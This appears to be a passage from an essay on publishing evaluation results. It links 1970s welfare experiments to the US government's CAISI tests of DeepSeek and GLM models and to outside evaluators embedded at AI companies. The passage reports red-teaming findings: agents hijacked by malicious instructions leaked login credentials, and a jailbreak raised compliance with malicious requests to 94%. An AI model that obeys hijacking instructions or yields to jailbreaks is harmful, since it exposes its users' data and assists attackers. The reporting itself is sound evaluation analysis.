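GAO found that the welfare department had no plan for reporting results. Staff decided case by case what to publish. The department's report on the rural trial appeared three years after fieldwork ended. Its interim report on work in Seattle and Denver stayed in draft for about two years because officials could not decide what it should cover and had nobody free to finish it. In the same month as GAO's audit, Moffitt wrote that findings had come out "in uneven spurts".

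GAO recommended that the department summarize all four trials in plain language for legislators and programme managers, and share with other agencies what it had learned about running experiments. It also advised that whenever Congress authorized research of this kind, it should require agencies to name the expected users, find out what those users needed, and set procedures for releasing interim and final results.

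The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it but disputed some of the criticism. Its contractors had already produced nearly a hundred reports, memoranda and articles, and it lacked the staff to summarize them all. It thought a single plan for several experiments would be impractical and keep researchers from adapting as they learned. It also warned that passing every preliminary finding to senior officials "would create more problems than it solved". The Labor Department doubted that anyone could identify the users of such long projects in advance.

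Labor was right that nobody in 1968 could have known that Moynihan's subcommittee would want a marriage result from an experiment about work. But an agency can promise a report on a fixed date without knowing what it will contain. If the department had owed Congress a report every January, the January 1977 report could have included the marriage finding, eight months before officials testified on Carter's bill. Nobody could then have accused officials of timing the finding's release to suit the bill.

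The department did change some of its practices. It began requiring a brief summary of each contractor report and sending the summaries automatically to senior officials. It also cut the planned final report on Seattle and Denver from seven volumes to two so that more people might read it.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

Even when a report comes out on time, officials can describe its results misleadingly. On 30 September 2025 the US government published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

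NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

| Subject | Main result |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks |
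| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance, across 13 benchmarks |
| Hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task |
| Jailbreaking | With a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models |
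| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

The jailbreaking result is the most useful to a reader because it gives both rates. A twelvefold difference in hijacking could mean rates of 1 and 12 percent, or of 5 and 60 percent, and a company might accept a 12 percent risk but not a 60 percent one. Readers need the rates for political content too. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one DeepSeek model, V3.1, repeated Party narratives in 5 percent of its answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese.

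The cost result depended on the choice of a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini. That choice made sense for a buyer who wants the cheapest model that can do the job, but it did not show that American models in general cost less. NIST's opening summary still listed cost among the areas where DeepSeek lagged behind "U.S. models". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* then reported that the American models cost around 35 percent less and won in all tests, although NIST had claimed the saving for only one model and wins on almost every benchmark.

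Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, went further, saying the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, so it had no evidence about French or Canadian models, for example. Axios reports that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking result was relevant to that bill, but the cost comparison was not.

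Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford makes open models with few restrictions and so has an interest in the dispute, but some of the criticisms are sound. CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias, and outsiders could not repeat its private tests. Hartford also objected that NIST had not clearly distinguished DeepSeek's app, which sends user data to China, from a downloaded model, which can run on the user's own computer and send nothing.

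That last objection does not invalidate the security results. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the downloaded models itself, so its tests apply to people who do the same. A model that an attacker can hijack is dangerous even if it contains no hidden spying code. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent out users' login credentials.

Hartford also complained that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral. This is only partly right, because the comparison included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is an open model. Still, with only one American open model, a reader cannot tell how much of the gap in jailbreaking came from DeepSeek's own choices and how much from lighter safety training across open models generally.

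### What later evaluations changed

CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the results without quoting any official. This time it explained how it had chosen the American model for the cost comparison. It ruled out models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text companies bill by, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

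CAISI also printed the prices, which show why neither model is always cheaper. A task that involves reading 100,000 tokens and writing 20,000 costs about 24 cents with DeepSeek and 17 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Both companies discount input stored from an earlier request, so if the models can reuse such input, the task costs about 7 cents with DeepSeek and 10 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

The choice of tests mattered just as much for capability. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, V4 roughly matched American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was about eight months behind. V4 scored 90 percent on a public set of science questions, against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and slightly beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

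One possible reason is that public questions had leaked into the training data, and another is that the private test measures a different skill. The risk of such leaks is the best argument for the private tests that Hartford disliked.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a statistical method developed for school exams, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. If θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty, the chance of success is:

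p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converted ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, give or take 28, and Opus 4.6 scored 999, give or take 27. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about three-quarters of the time. CAISI gave a range for each score but none for the lag of "about 8 months", which is easier to remember. It also said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, but a reader would need a dated copy of that commitment to check.

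CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) made conflicting claims easier to compare by setting out, for each subject, CAISI's overall judgement, its results and anything the Chinese developer, Z.ai, had reported. Z.ai had placed its model between two recent versions of Anthropic's Opus in coding. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for coding, but did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private programming test. It also disclosed that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

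The security results were mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI added that anyone running an open model can remove its safeguards, so the refusal tests measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

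Neither of these 2026 evaluations includes the test of Party narratives, although NIST published one for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model.

### When the tester's department also makes policy

The Commerce Department promotes American AI and also oversees CAISI, the centre that compares it with Chinese AI. The welfare department had a similar conflict in 1977, when it was responsible for both the Seattle-Denver results and most of Carter's bill. Readers can partly protect themselves by checking whether each official statement matches something the testers measured. CAISI measured how often DeepSeek models obeyed malicious instructions, but not whether relying on foreign AI is shortsighted, which depends on the alternatives and on what the buyer wants to do.

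Results that hurt the Commerce Department's case deserve some extra trust. Its officials had little to gain from a finding that one Chinese model was cheaper than its closest American rival, or that another was probably the best open model in the world. CAISI published both, which suggests that its staff reported what they found.

This check works only for results that the government allows the centre to publish. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on leading models' capabilities. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, described the centre as a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), also from the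 Associated Press, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The centre continued to publish some material. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated a month after Hsiao's report. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. A draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task is on the same list and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The list appears under the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

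Selective publication can mislead even if every published number is right. Suppose a centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models, and three in each group fail. If it reports only on the Chinese models, the public learns of their three failures but not of the three American ones. CAISI has not gone that far, because the GLM-5.2 assessment also gives scores for American models. But the public could judge better if CAISI listed every evaluation it started, including those whose results it kept secret.

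The government has been reluctant to disclose even the rules for testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents about its voluntary AI testing programme, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, calls for public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Public benchmarks would answer the complaint that nobody can repeat CAISI's tests, but developers could train on them. A centre could publish its methods and some sample tasks, keep the rest secret, and let a foreign institute run the full test. The American and British institutes have already collaborated on evaluations.

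### Who may publish

AI companies have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, where they can see evidence that public tests would not reveal. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help attackers. Evaluators can examine that material and report their conclusions.

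The arrangements differ in who controls the final text.

| Evaluator | Who publishes | What the other party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Research Institute (SRI), 1970s | SRI, in memoranda and journals | The welfare department chose what to tell Congress |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | The assessors | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
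| The US government's centre | The centre | The administration can reportedly stop publication |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but a company can remove much of the evidence from a report without a veto. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help other developers move faster.

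METR limited the damage from Anthropic's redactions to its report. It freely published its main conclusions about risk, disclosed the redactions, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know which parts they have to take on trust. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. A regulator relying on the report should ask to see the full version or have a second evaluator review it.

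Under the terms OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it can request a delay in publication. This could matter as much as redaction. If a company replaces its leading model every four months and an evaluator agrees to wait two months, the model will be halfway through its time as the leading model before the public reads about its risks. An evaluator could publish the date of any request and how long it agreed to wait.

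Access also doesn't guarantee a good test. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

SRI's researchers were freer to publish than today's evaluators, but their journal article did not lead the welfare department to tell the House about the marriage finding. The right to publish is not enough unless someone is responsible for sending the results to the people making the decision.

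### A one-page report for a regulator

Decision-makers who hear about a result may still not hear about its limits. After the Minneapolis experiment, some states made arrest mandatory against the researchers' advice. People can also read too much into a disappointing result, such as the Active Site trial's. That trial was too small to rule out a large benefit from AI.

A short standard report could put those limits next to the result. It would also need an expiry date, because a finding about one model may not hold for its successor. In September 2025 CAISI found that the best DeepSeek model cost more than a comparable American one, but by the following April a new DeepSeek model was cheaper on most benchmarks.

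The marriage finding of August 1976, which covered the first 24 months of payments, can serve as an example. The ratios below are the two-year figures that SRI later gave the Senate, so the 1976 estimates may have differed slightly. The range for white couples is a rough reconstruction. It assumes that 40 percent of the couples in Cain and Wissoker's later sample were white, which gives about 242 control couples and 592 with a guaranteed income. If 5.6 percent of the controls separated each year, about 26 control couples and 111 others would have separated within two years. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then about:

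√(1/26 + 1/111) = 0.22

Dividing and multiplying 1.85 by e^(1.96 × 0.22), or about 1.54, gives a range from 1.2 to 2.8.

| Item | Report of 31 August 1976 |
|---|---|
| Question | Do couples separate more often with a guaranteed income than under existing welfare? |
| Estimate and range | Compared with controls, the separation rate was 1.85 times as high for white couples (range roughly 1.2 to 2.8), 1.48 times for Black couples and 1.12 times for Hispanic couples. For white couples, this means about 19 in 100 separating within two years instead of 11. |
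| What was not tested | A permanent or national programme; a plan with a work requirement or public jobs; cities other than Seattle and Denver. Many of the couples could also get job training, so the estimate may not reflect cash alone. |
| Who has checked it | Only SRI, which produced it. No outside team has reanalysed the data. SRI has not reported whether the groups were alike before payments began. |
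| What would change the conclusion | A ratio close to 1 in the third year; very different results in the two cities; evidence that couples who left the study had separated at different rates in the two groups. |
| Expires | When SRI has analysed the third year, or on 31 August 1977, whichever comes first. |

This report would have expired just before officials testified to the House in September 1977, so they would have had to ask SRI for a new one or tell the House that they had no current estimate. A House member who read that nobody had compared the groups' circumstances from before the trial could also have asked SRI to make that comparison.
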